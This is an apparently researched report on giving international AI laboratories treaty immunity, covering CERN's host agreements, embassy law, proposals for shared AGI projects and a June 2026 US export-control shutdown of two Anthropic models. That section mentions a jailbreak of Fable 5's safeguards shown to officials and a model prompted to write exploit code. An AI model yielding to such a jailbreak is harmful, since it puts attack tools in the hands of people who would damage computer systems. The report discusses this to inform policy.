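# Legal immunity for international AI research sites, and the risk that states compete for them or seize them

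## What an international AI site with legal immunity would be

An international AI site with legal immunity would be a laboratory or data centre that several states run together, in a country whose government has promised by treaty not to enter it, search it, sue it or confiscate its property. Embassies and international organisations already have this kind of protection, but no known AI laboratory does. The idea appeals to people who want the most powerful AI built or studied somewhere that no single government controls. They most often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France, as a precedent.

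If several states build an AI laboratory together, it has to be located somewhere, and one government commands the police and the army there. What would stop that government from seizing the laboratory depends partly on what the laboratory contains.

### What there is to take

Much of an AI laboratory's value lies in its *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. A careful site would have safeguards that slow copying, so it may take hours instead. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owners may never learn that it happened, and a court order cannot reliably recover a file once others have copied it.

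Someone who copies a trained model gets something very expensive for almost nothing. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million, and they project $1.1 billion for 2026 and $6.6 billion for 2028. They warn that the method behind such figures is unreliable, and other forecasts were much higher. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

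*Compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, can't be copied or quickly moved. By the same estimates, a leading cluster cost about $3 billion in 2025 and would cost over $20 billion in 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this scale helps regulators, because frontier models (the most capable of their time) need "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and chips from a concentrated supply chain. The scale also makes the site easy for the host's army to surround. But the chips would age, and a government that had seized an international laboratory could hardly count on new deliveries. Abecassis and colleagues concede that their own plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of which US companies sell.

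The site would also depend on its staff, because AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets and researchers carry much of the know-how in their heads. A government can detain researchers, refuse them visas or forbid its own citizens to work abroad, but it cannot easily make them do good research. Abecassis and colleagues attribute Meta's trouble in reaching the frontier partly to a shortage of leading researchers, despite its ample compute and data. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. An international laboratory would therefore have a wide pool to recruit from, and many governments would have some power over its staff.

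In most places the host state already controls the supply of electricity and network access, so it can cut off either one without seizing anything or entering the site. Several proposals would keep the laboratory off the internet, so cutting the network connection would matter less, but the chips would still need constant power.

### The legal terms

The *host state* of an international AI site is the country where the site is located. A *home state* is a country whose law binds the laboratory's company, staff or suppliers wherever the site is. If a laboratory in Geneva used American chips and had a Canadian director, Switzerland would be its host state, but the United States and Canada could each still apply their laws to part of it.

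States that want to own a laboratory jointly would normally create an *international organisation*, a body set up by treaty with its own legal personality, which lets it own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. A *host agreement* with the state where the site is located then sets the site's legal status. CERN has two host agreements because its site crosses the border between France and Switzerland. The Swiss agreement dates from 1955 and the French one from 1965, with a revision in 1972, according to the preamble of a CERN treaty reproduced in the Dutch government's legal database (Overheid.nl, 2007).

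In an interview published by CERN, its legal counsel Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss gave the basic reason for such agreements. Without them, each state where the organisation works could decide who gets a work permit and could tax the other members' contributions. One member could then influence a shared project and take money from it.

*Inviolability* is the rule that host officials may not enter an organization's premises, or search or take its archives, without its consent. At CERN, according to a slide presentation by Gröniger-Voss (2007), no national authority has access to the site unless the Director-General approves. The convention on the UN's own privileges and immunities (United Nations, 1946) contains a similar rule, which also covers all the UN's archives and documents "wherever located". For an AI laboratory, the rule on archives may matter more than the rule on buildings, if model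 weights count as archives. The drafters of 1946 had paper in mind, so anyone drafting a treaty for an AI site would do better to name the weights than to leave a court to decide whether they are covered.

Immunity itself comes in two kinds. *Immunity from jurisdiction* protects a body from being sued or prosecuted in the host state's courts. *Immunity from seizure* protects its property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and the enforcement of judgments. The UN convention contains both, and its ban on interference with property covers executive, administrative, judicial and legislative action. Because such a clause also binds the legislature, a parliament that nationalised a site protected by a similar one would break international law even if it followed its own constitution.

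The protected body can give up its immunity in a particular case, which lawyers call a *waiver*, but waiving immunity from lawsuits does not waive immunity from enforcement. If the laboratory lets an unpaid builder sue it in the local courts and the builder wins, the builder still cannot send bailiffs to collect chips. For diplomats, enforcement requires a second waiver, according to the American restatement of diplomatic law, *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises* (2025). The UN convention is stricter, and a waiver under it never extends to enforcement against the organisation's property.

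Most laws still apply to people and places with legal immunity. American lawyers distinguish a state's power to make law for someone, its power to judge them, and its power to compel them by arrest or seizure. Immunity from jurisdiction prevents courts from judging them, and inviolability prevents police from using arrest or seizure. A foreign diplomat in Washington, for example, must obey traffic laws and fire regulations, but the police cannot arrest them for a breach.

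International organisations can go further than this on some points. CERN states that national and European data protection laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, do not apply to it. A regulator might understandably dislike an AI developer having such a large exemption. Gröniger-Voss insists that CERN does not work in a "legal vacuum", because it has to settle its disputes by other means. Staff take their claims to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, and independent experts appointed by the parties decide disputes with contractors. Those channels serve people who have a contract with CERN and would do less for an outsider harmed by an AI model.

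Most international organisations have only *functional immunity*, which covers what their official purposes require. UN officials have immunity for what they say, write and do in their official capacity, and the Secretary-General must lift it where it would impede justice and lifting it would not harm the organisation. CERN's rule for its staff is similar, but CERN considers requests to lift immunity solely in light of its own interest. Diplomats at embassies have much broader immunity, because the host state cannot prosecute them for anything and can only send them home.

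The scope of the immunity would therefore depend heavily on how the founding treaty defines the organisation's purpose. A laboratory with a mandate for safety research would have a weak claim to immunity for a commercial chatbot business, and a weaker one for weapons work, while one with a mandate "to develop advanced AI" could claim immunity for nearly everything it did.

The last limit is that a host agreement binds only the host state. CERN learned this while building the Large Hadron Collider, whose 1,232 main magnets each contained some twenty major components. More than twenty firms in about ten countries made and assembled these components, which continually crossed EU borders, and the customs exemptions that Switzerland and France had granted no longer covered the charges. CERN's members had to negotiate a further treaty, which took two years to draft and needed twelve ratifications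 to enter into force. When it did, the United States, Russia and India, all contributors to the collider, were still outside it. An AI site would face a more serious version of this problem, because no promise by the host could oblige the US government to keep licensing chips.

### An embassy is not foreign soil

People often explain such a site by comparing it to an embassy. An embassy stands on the host state's territory, though people who make the comparison often think of it as part of the sending country. Beichen Ding, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Is an Embassy “Territory”?* (2026), traces that idea to early international lawyers such as Hugo Grotius, who treated ambassadors as if they were outside the host's territory. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 replaced that fiction. Under Article 21, the host state helps the foreign mission find premises "on its territory", so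 the land remains the host's.

A recent arbitration considered whether an embassy is part of the territory of the state it represents. Spentech, a Kenyan company, had a contract to build the United Arab Emirates' embassy in Mogadishu, Somalia. When payment problems arose, it sued the Emirates under an investment treaty that protects investments "in the territory of" the Emirates, arguing that the embassy compound qualified. The tribunal disagreed, reasoning that the Vienna Convention does not transfer sovereignty and only regulates the privileges and immunities a mission needs to function in another country.

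The protection is still strong. The Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States, counts 193 states as parties to the Vienna Convention and holds that the inviolability of embassy premises allows no exception. Lawyers and journalists sometimes loosely describe sites with this kind of protection as having *extraterritorial status*, which does little harm if they mean only that local officials must stay out. An "extraterritorial" AI laboratory would still be on the host's land and connected to its grid, and its safety would depend on the host keeping its promise.

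The comparison has another weakness. In Ding's account, embassy law is stable because it is mutual. Every government that hosts embassies also has embassies abroad, so a government that storms one puts its own at risk. An international laboratory has no territory on which it could retaliate, so its member states would have to agree to retaliate on its behalf.

### The proposals so far

Proposals for shared AI sites differ widely in how much a host state could seize, and few discuss the host at length.

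The oldest proposal is a "CERN for AI", a joint public laboratory for AI research. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested it at a summit there in 2017. GCSP notes that the phrase is still ambiguous and can refer to training frontier models, building socially useful applications, or doing basic research on safety. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, describes many versions. In one, by the German computer scientist Philipp Slusallek, data and knowledge would flow freely between collaborators, which would leave a host little to steal. Another, from the open-source network LAION, is a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Under *CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, the EU would spend €35 billion over three years on one hub for researchers and up to five for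 compute. The plan's published summary does not mention immunity.

According to an essay from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, CERN is better insulated from political pressure than even national laboratories because its treaty status brings privileges and immunities and governments fund it directly. That seems right about pressure from any one government, but member states acting together can still bring politics in, as CERN's council did when it suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. The essay also predicts that a CERN for AI would probably not control the most capable models and would depend on companies for access to them. If so, the site would not hold what a state would most want to seize.

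Ian Hogarth's "island" goes much further. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies who later chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, described it as a thought experiment in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Experts trying to build AI more capable than people would work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. All other attempts to build such AI would be illegal, and products could leave the island only once they were provably safe. Hogarth cites CERN as the precedent for taking the profit motive out of dangerous research, but he doesn't mention immunity or say whose island it would be.

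Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an institution based on a similar idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) MAGIC would be the only body in the world permitted to train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and its members would ban such training everywhere else. Its site should be in a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location". The paper deliberately leaves the legal details aside, and immunity plays no part in its main argument.

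This gap is awkward for two reasons. First, a monopoly would put all of the world's most advanced AI inside one country, or a handful of countries if the alternative of a small network of laboratories were chosen, so a host state would have a stronger reason to break its word than any host state before it. Second, the plan would threaten scientists with imprisonment for breaking secrecy. An international organisation has no prisons or criminal courts of its own, so some state would have to supply them, and a site wholly outside national law could not enforce its own security rules.

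Three other models come up later in this report. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the treaty organisation that ran the first global satellite network. A US-led group of states would pay companies to build AGI in data centres spread across the members' territory. The draft treaty has no immunity clause. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a partnership in which mid-sized powers that cannot match the United States or China alone would pool their compute, staff and data. That design does not include immunity either. Immunity is central to the third model, the *data embassy*, which is a data centre in one country whose contents are governed by another country's law. States devised data embassies to protect stored government records, so running a laboratory inside one would be a new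 use.

### Two dangers, and three responses

A site like this could go wrong in two quite different ways, and arguments about it tend to slide from one to the other.

In a *hosting contest*, states compete to have a laboratory on their territory or to sponsor one of their own. This could do harm even if every host honours its agreement, because laboratories might settle wherever the terms are loosest, or several well-protected projects might race each other where there had been only one. In a seizure for military use, during a crisis or just before one, a single government decides that the weights or chips are worth more than its reputation and takes them. This breaches the agreement unless the drafters left an exception for emergencies.

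Governments' past bids for headquarters and factories are evidence of how states might compete for a site, and their treatment of embassies, banks and foreign property in wartime is evidence of whether they might seize one. Remedies for the two risks may conflict. Stronger immunity gives a state more to lose by seizing a site, but it also makes the site more attractive to a developer that wants to escape regulation.

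A site can also have military uses without being seized. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members of the partnership they describe. A host state that sent soldiers into such a laboratory would be stealing from its partners rather than militarising a peaceful site.

Some people who take these dangers seriously want an international organisation with a host agreement and immunity strong enough to stop any one government from using the laboratory for its own purposes. Others think a laboratory this important should stay under national control, where a government can inspect, regulate and defend it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) takes this second view, and many of its concerns are about Chinese espionage and American reliance on Chinese-made parts for data centres, neither of which a host agreement would address.

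The remaining group doubts that promises will hold and prefers safeguards that work without them. In Forethought's design, each member state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and all the founding members would have access to switches that can shut down the data centres. These safeguards mainly protect against the United States, which is the project's largest shareholder and hosts half its computing power. A treaty could require both immunity and safeguards of this kind, so the disagreement is largely about which would still work if a government decided to seize the site.

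## The case for putting an AI laboratory beyond one government's reach

### Concentration of power

The most far-reaching reason to share an AI laboratory is that a government which alone controlled the best AI might end up controlling everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, worries mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation could help build the next, and a lead of a few months might become too large for anyone to close. In the more extreme scenario Forethought describes, AI algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the economy might double every year. Other countries would then have little bargaining power, and the leading country's own citizens might be little better off if their government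 turned authoritarian.

Forethought would therefore like a coalition of democracies to run the project. It argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, but that a project run by one country depends on whichever leader that country has. If one leader in ten had such ambitions, independently of the others, a single-country project would have a 10% risk of depending on such a leader, while the chance that at least five of a coalition's nine leaders shared those ambitions would be below one in a thousand. Each coalition member would also worry that the others might push it aside, and so would insist on checks from the start.

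Forethought's own design gets only part of this benefit, because votes are allotted by investment and the United States, with 52% of the shares, can decide any question that needs only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the values it is trained to follow, and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine countries that Forethought suggests. But companies may buy shares without getting votes, and if they bought all of the 23% on offer, the United States would hold just over two-thirds of the remaining votes. The founders' consent would then be the only check on major decisions. Forethought defends the American majority as necessary for American participation, since the most likely alternative is that the United States dominates AI without partners.

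Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has a similar worry about the United States and China together, and has said he does not want two hegemons to divide the world between them. These two countries control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

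Shared control would do little about any of this unless the shared laboratory led the field. If American and Chinese companies stayed ahead, a protected laboratory in Geneva would be one more competitor and would not reduce their power. Forethought, like the MAGIC proposal, would have members ban frontier training outside the project, but then the project itself would concentrate power. Forethought concedes that a central project could bring more abuse of power and less innovation than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because AI may speed up its own software progress only modestly. If leads grow slowly, rivals can catch up, and one government's hold on one laboratory is a much smaller danger.

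If leads do grow quickly, the argument supports immunity as well as shared voting, because council votes do little good if the host government can send soldiers into the data centres after losing a vote.

### Insulation from politics

Chatham House claims that treaty status insulates CERN from politics. A national laboratory gets its budget from one parliament and its instructions from one government, whereas CERN gets its money from all its member states, of which there were 23 in 2022. Each state sends two delegates to the council, one representing its government and the other its scientists, but has a single vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so no member can dictate to the others. Immunity stops the two host states from using their police or courts to get what they failed to get in the council.

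The CERN council's treatment of Russia is a good test. Russia was never a member, but it had signed a cooperation agreement in 1993 and had observer status. On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council met in a closed emergency session, suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. According to the council paper (CERN, 2022), the decision required two-thirds of all member states, or at least 16 of the 23. *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (CERN, 2022) records that delegates justified the decision by recalling that CERN was founded after the Second World War for the peaceful pursuit of science.

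According to CERN, its scientists also withdrew that month from scientific committees in Russia and Belarus, joint events stopped, and it took on no new associates from institutions in either country. In December 2023 the council decided to end the cooperation agreements when they expired, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia (CERN, 2023). Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) reports that about 350 Russian scientists had to leave. Some Russians stayed under other agreements, and Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) notes that the council made an exception for one nuclear physics laboratory.

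CERN also followed its members' politics when its legal status might have let it stay out of them. Science Business reported in March 2022 that the laboratory would comply with EU sanctions on Russia, including the ban on technology exports. The European Molecular Biology Organization, by contrast, condemned the war in Ukraine but had not frozen its ties with Russia when Science Business compared the two.

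Chatham House counts the suspension in CERN's favour because the council was able to protect the laboratory from an individual state's actions. Moscow criticised the decision to end cooperation. Both reactions are consistent with CERN being insulated from any one government but not from a large majority of its members.

Expulsion from an AI laboratory would harm a partner much more than expulsion from CERN. CERN publishes its physics, so a physicist in Moscow can still read the results. An AI laboratory with dangerous models would keep the weights secret. A state that had paid for years could lose access to everything, while the remaining members kept a model it had helped build. A government that foresaw this might decline to join, or might demand its own copy of the weights in advance, which would make them harder to secure.

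The council at least gave Russia notice. Almost 33 months passed between the suspension of Russia's observer status and the end of cooperation, and its scientists could plan around a published date. Foreign users of an American AI company got no notice in June 2026.

### Trust, and the export controls of June 2026

Partners in a shared laboratory have to put in money, staff and data long before they get much back. They are unlikely to do so if one government can lock them out. People who make this argument now usually cite what happened to two Anthropic models.

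On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprinted Bloomberg's report of the letter. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

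Lutnick used an *export control*, a rule that requires a government licence before goods, software or technology pass to foreigners. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a *deemed export*, and it is why an order about exports could apply to an engineer in a Californian office. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

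In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for US export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

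Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks it refused. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said that the rules did not require them to.

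Anthropic disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave the company's account of the evidence. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. The company adds that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the fix. If so, the findings of the department's own experts hardly supported a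 worldwide ban. Some suspected a grudge, because Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute.

Most of the legal objections concern the word "export". Someone who uses Fable from abroad sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but the weights stay with Anthropic. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreign national.

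The government could answer that remote access can leak a model's capability through *distillation*, even if the weights never move. In distillation, a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unconvincing because the same rules exempt compiled software from deemed-export controls, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the government's authority "plausible". He thinks that controls fit the weights best and could arguably reach particular dangerous outputs, but doubts that they extend to all remote use by foreigners.

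On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick the questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, what technical evaluations the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who in the administration could restore access. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

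The government restored access in stages, starting with US institutions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 of them and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and he restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models before release, staff to help test them, and a large allocation of computing power. At the end of June it was still discussing with the government when its foreign cyberdefence partners could use Mythos 5 again.

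The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it alarmed politicians and officials in Europe. Al Carns, a British MP, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access to Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. According to Semafor, European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. They have some reason to expect more shutdowns. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate, and the Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, has said the government will probably use such controls again.

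The reaction gives the trust argument only partial support. Most of the politicians Nolan quotes wanted their own AI on their own soil. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) likewise urges France and Europe to build their own frontier research and recruit engineers from abroad. A French national laboratory would free France from dependence on the United States but leave a German partner dependent on France. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, came closest to proposing a shared laboratory when he called for the EU to pool computing power with middle powers such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, but such a consortium could exist without legal immunity. Statements made within days of a shock are also weak evidence of what governments will pay for. The EU had announced a plan for technological independence on 3 June, before the cut-off,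 and had not settled how to finance it.

The treatment of Anthropic's staff is stronger evidence. Most researchers at an international laboratory would be foreigners in the host state, wherever it was. If the laboratory were in the United States without special status, a letter like Lutnick's could cut most of them off from their own models in an evening. Rozenshtein observes that a ban on foreign staff might also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that prompted it. A government would want a treaty ruling out such a ban before it sent its best scientists to the laboratory.

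### Whether immunity would have changed anything in June

Immunity would probably have changed very little for Anthropic itself. Lutnick wrote to the company, and it complied without any official entering a building or confiscating a chip. Inviolability and immunity from seizure would not have relieved Anthropic, an American company, of its duties under American law. The letter would have bound it even if it had moved its laboratory to an inviolable campus in Geneva.

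An international organisation that owned the models would have been in a better position, at least if its site were in the United States under a host agreement like the UN's. American courts could not have tried it, so the government would have had little ability to enforce penalties. The organisation could also have argued that the order was executive interference with its property, which the UN convention forbids. The US government would presumably have replied that a licence requirement regulates what the organisation does without taking anything from it. Drafters could avoid that argument with a clause stating that sharing technology among the organisation's own staff, whatever their nationality, does not count as an export.

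Such a clause would not protect the companies around the organisation. Anthropic also sold access to Fable through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an organisation that did the same would have depended on firms that Lutnick could write to directly. Forethought's plan has a bigger gap, because the organisation would own the models but pay one or more companies, perhaps Anthropic, to develop them. Lutnick could have sent his letter to the contractor, and the people developing the models would have lost access to them even though the organisation kept its immunity.

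The safety laboratory Chatham House has in mind would have fared worst, because it would probably study models that companies built and controlled. Its foreign researchers would have lost Fable on the same Friday evening as everyone else, even if the host state had promised to leave them alone.

To keep working through June, a laboratory would have needed its own copy of the weights outside the United States, on its own chips, with staff who could ignore an order from Washington. Immunity becomes useful once it has these, because the new host might be tempted to take the weights. The number of such staff and chips depends on how far home states' laws apply abroad, and American law applies widely outside the United States. The laboratory might also choose to comply. CERN followed EU sanctions in 2022, and an AI laboratory that needed its next shipment of American chips would have at least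 as strong a reason to stay on good terms with the US government.

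## What a guarantee would have to say

Even if several states have the chips, the staff, their own copy of the weights and a country willing to host their laboratory, their lawyers must still decide what kind of document the host should sign and what to put in it. The kind of document matters most if the host changes its mind, because it determines who can cancel the promise.

### Who can cancel the promise

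A contract between the laboratory and the host government is the quickest guarantee to write and the weakest. The host's own law usually governs it, and the host's parliament can change that law. A court that finds a breach will normally award money, which doesn't undo the copying of model weights. Oil and mining companies that invest abroad often ask for arbitration in another country and a clause that freezes the law as of the day of signing. Those terms make a breach more expensive, but the ministry that signs a contract can seldom make promises on behalf of prosecutors.

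A statute binds the police and the courts directly, but the host state can repeal it. In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the president grant immunity by executive order to an international organisation that the country belongs to, and narrow or withdraw it the same way. A laboratory with no other protection could therefore lose its immunity by the president's decision alone.

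A treaty between two states is harder to get out of, because a government can't use its own legislation to excuse a breach. Estonia signed one in 2017 for its data embassy in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government databases in case it loses the originals at home. Either government can end such a treaty on the terms written into it, and the two can agree to change it at any time. That suits Estonia, which controls everything on its servers. A laboratory with nine member states would get much less from it, because only one of them could be Luxembourg's treaty partner, and that government's law would apply to the laboratory's contents. The other eight would then depend on that government instead of on Luxembourg.

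At CERN, more states share the power to cancel. CERN's founding convention, which twelve European governments signed in 1953, creates the organisation, limits it to non-military research and gives it legal personality. Every member state must consent to any change to the convention. A member can leave after giving notice, and the organisation carries on without it. The host agreements with Switzerland and France contain the detailed rules on premises, archives and police. If Switzerland ended its agreement, CERN would still exist, own its magnets and have a large site in France, where the French agreement would continue to apply.

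An AI laboratory could copy this arrangement on purpose, with data centres in two countries and a host agreement for each. Neither host could then cancel the whole guarantee, although either could still seize whatever was in its territory. Splitting the chips evenly would halve the number one host could take, but this may not protect the model weights, because a host that seized one complete copy would have the whole model.

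An organisation can get legal immunity without a founding treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps people caught up in wars, began in 1863 as a private association under Swiss law, and Swiss citizens still make up its governing assembly. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, count more than 110 states that grant it privileges and immunities, mostly modelled on the UN's. Governments grant these because they gave the ICRC a role in the Geneva Conventions, and because warring parties admit it to places such as prisons only if they trust it to keep their secrets. A non-profit AI laboratory could ask for the same treatment, but it would have to persuade each government, and no treaty gives it a comparable role.

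The ICRC also has the most useful text for anyone drafting an AI site's guarantee. In June 2022 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg for a new office dealing with cyberspace, which took effect in September 2023. The agreement takes several provisions from Estonia's treaty and explicitly applies the old rules of inviolability to servers, software and data. Raab-Gray and Marelli both work for the ICRC, so they tend to favour the wider reading where the wording is ambiguous, and a Luxembourg court might not always follow them.

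### Legal personality and premises

A guarantee would first have to give the organisation legal personality, which for an AI laboratory would also settle who owns the models. If the organisation pays a company to build them and has legal personality in that company's home state, it can sue there to recover its weights. Without legal personality, the weights would probably belong to the company or to whichever member state paid for the work.

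The clause on premises has to cover machines in buildings that the laboratory may not own. Luxembourg's agreement with the ICRC treats data centres separately from offices. It protects the part of a data centre that the ICRC uses, whether the government provides it or a commercial firm rents it out. No Luxembourg official, "administrative, judicial, military or police", may enter that part without the approval of the ICRC's representative. Raab-Gray and Marelli say lawyers have not settled whether a data centre counts as an organisation's "premises". They think racks reserved for one organisation probably could count, but shared cloud servers could not. An AI laboratory's treaty should therefore name its data centres and mark their boundaries on a plan.

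Luxembourg can presume that it has the ICRC's approval to enter in a fire, or in another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The exception makes sense for the ICRC because its staff may be asleep when a server room catches fire, and the agreement doesn't extend it to the ICRC's offices. At an AI laboratory, the same exception could become the host state's easiest way to enter. If someone used the laboratory's model to attack a hospital network, the interior minister could call that an emergency with some justification.

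It seems better for the exception to cover AI emergencies as well as fire, flood and similar physical accidents. The agreement would define what counts as an AI emergency and require inspectors from several member states to go in with the host's officials. People living in the host state have a reasonable claim to protection from a model that has gone badly wrong, and a government that had promised never to enter would probably break its word in the first real crisis. Even under the Luxembourg wording, permission to enter a room doesn't include permission to copy the disks, because a separate clause protects the archives.

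### Weights as archives

The agreement between Luxembourg and the ICRC defines "archives" to include all documents, data, equipment and installed software that the ICRC owns, uses or holds. Model weights would fit easily, as data or as part of the software. So would training data and records of experiments. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that the agreement also covers metadata, which would include logs of who had opened which file.

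These archives are inviolable "wherever located", which matters for a laboratory that rents its servers. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that data stored on a cloud company's machines remains part of an organisation's archives so long as the organisation keeps some control over it, even if that control isn't exclusive. They take their test from the lawyers Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, who ask whether the organisation can still access, change, delete or transfer the data.

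This test would be a problem for a laboratory that gives weights to its members. If a member state receives a full copy to run on its own machines, the laboratory can no longer delete that copy, so it probably would not count as part of the laboratory's archives. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the member states could have the same problem, because the organisation would not control the separate parts. The treaty could avoid this by declaring every copy and part to be the organisation's archives, whoever holds them.

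Stolen archives keep their legal protection, at least against the thief. After militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, they and Iranian officials publicly described documents from its files. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that Iran was still in breach of its duty to protect the archives. By the same reasoning, a host that copied a laboratory's weights would break its promise again each time it used them. Published archives get less protection. In *Bancoult* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that an American diplomatic cable WikiLeaks had put online could be used as evidence. A laboratory could therefore expect little help from the archives clause once its weights were on the internet.

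Luxembourg also cannot fulfil the phrase "wherever located" by itself, because its signature binds no other state. The ICRC was particularly worried about the American CLOUD Act of 2018, under which US authorities can require American cloud companies to hand over customers' data even when the servers are abroad. The act also allows agreements that let another country's authorities go directly to American companies, and American authorities go directly to that country's companies. Raab-Gray and Marelli knew of two, with Britain and Australia. A cloud company may be banned from telling the customer about an order, so the ICRC might never learn of an order it could object to.

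Luxembourg promised that, if it ever made an agreement of this type, it would state clearly that the agreement doesn't cover the ICRC's data. That closes one way of getting the data, but an American court could still order an American company to hand over data under American law. An AI laboratory that trained its models on such a company's cloud would be exposed to such an order. It would be safer if it used its own machines, or if the cloud company never held its encryption keys.

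The host also has to promise not to hack the site. Luxembourg agreed not to interfere with the ICRC's premises, property or archives "by cyber means", and not to intercept its communications passing through the country. The agreement doesn't define "cyber means", but Raab-Gray and Marelli read it as ruling out remote surveillance as well as deleting or altering data. For an AI laboratory, this may be the most important promise in the document and the hardest to check, since a host's intelligence service can copy model weights over a network without anyone entering the building.

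### Lawsuits, seizure and rented chips

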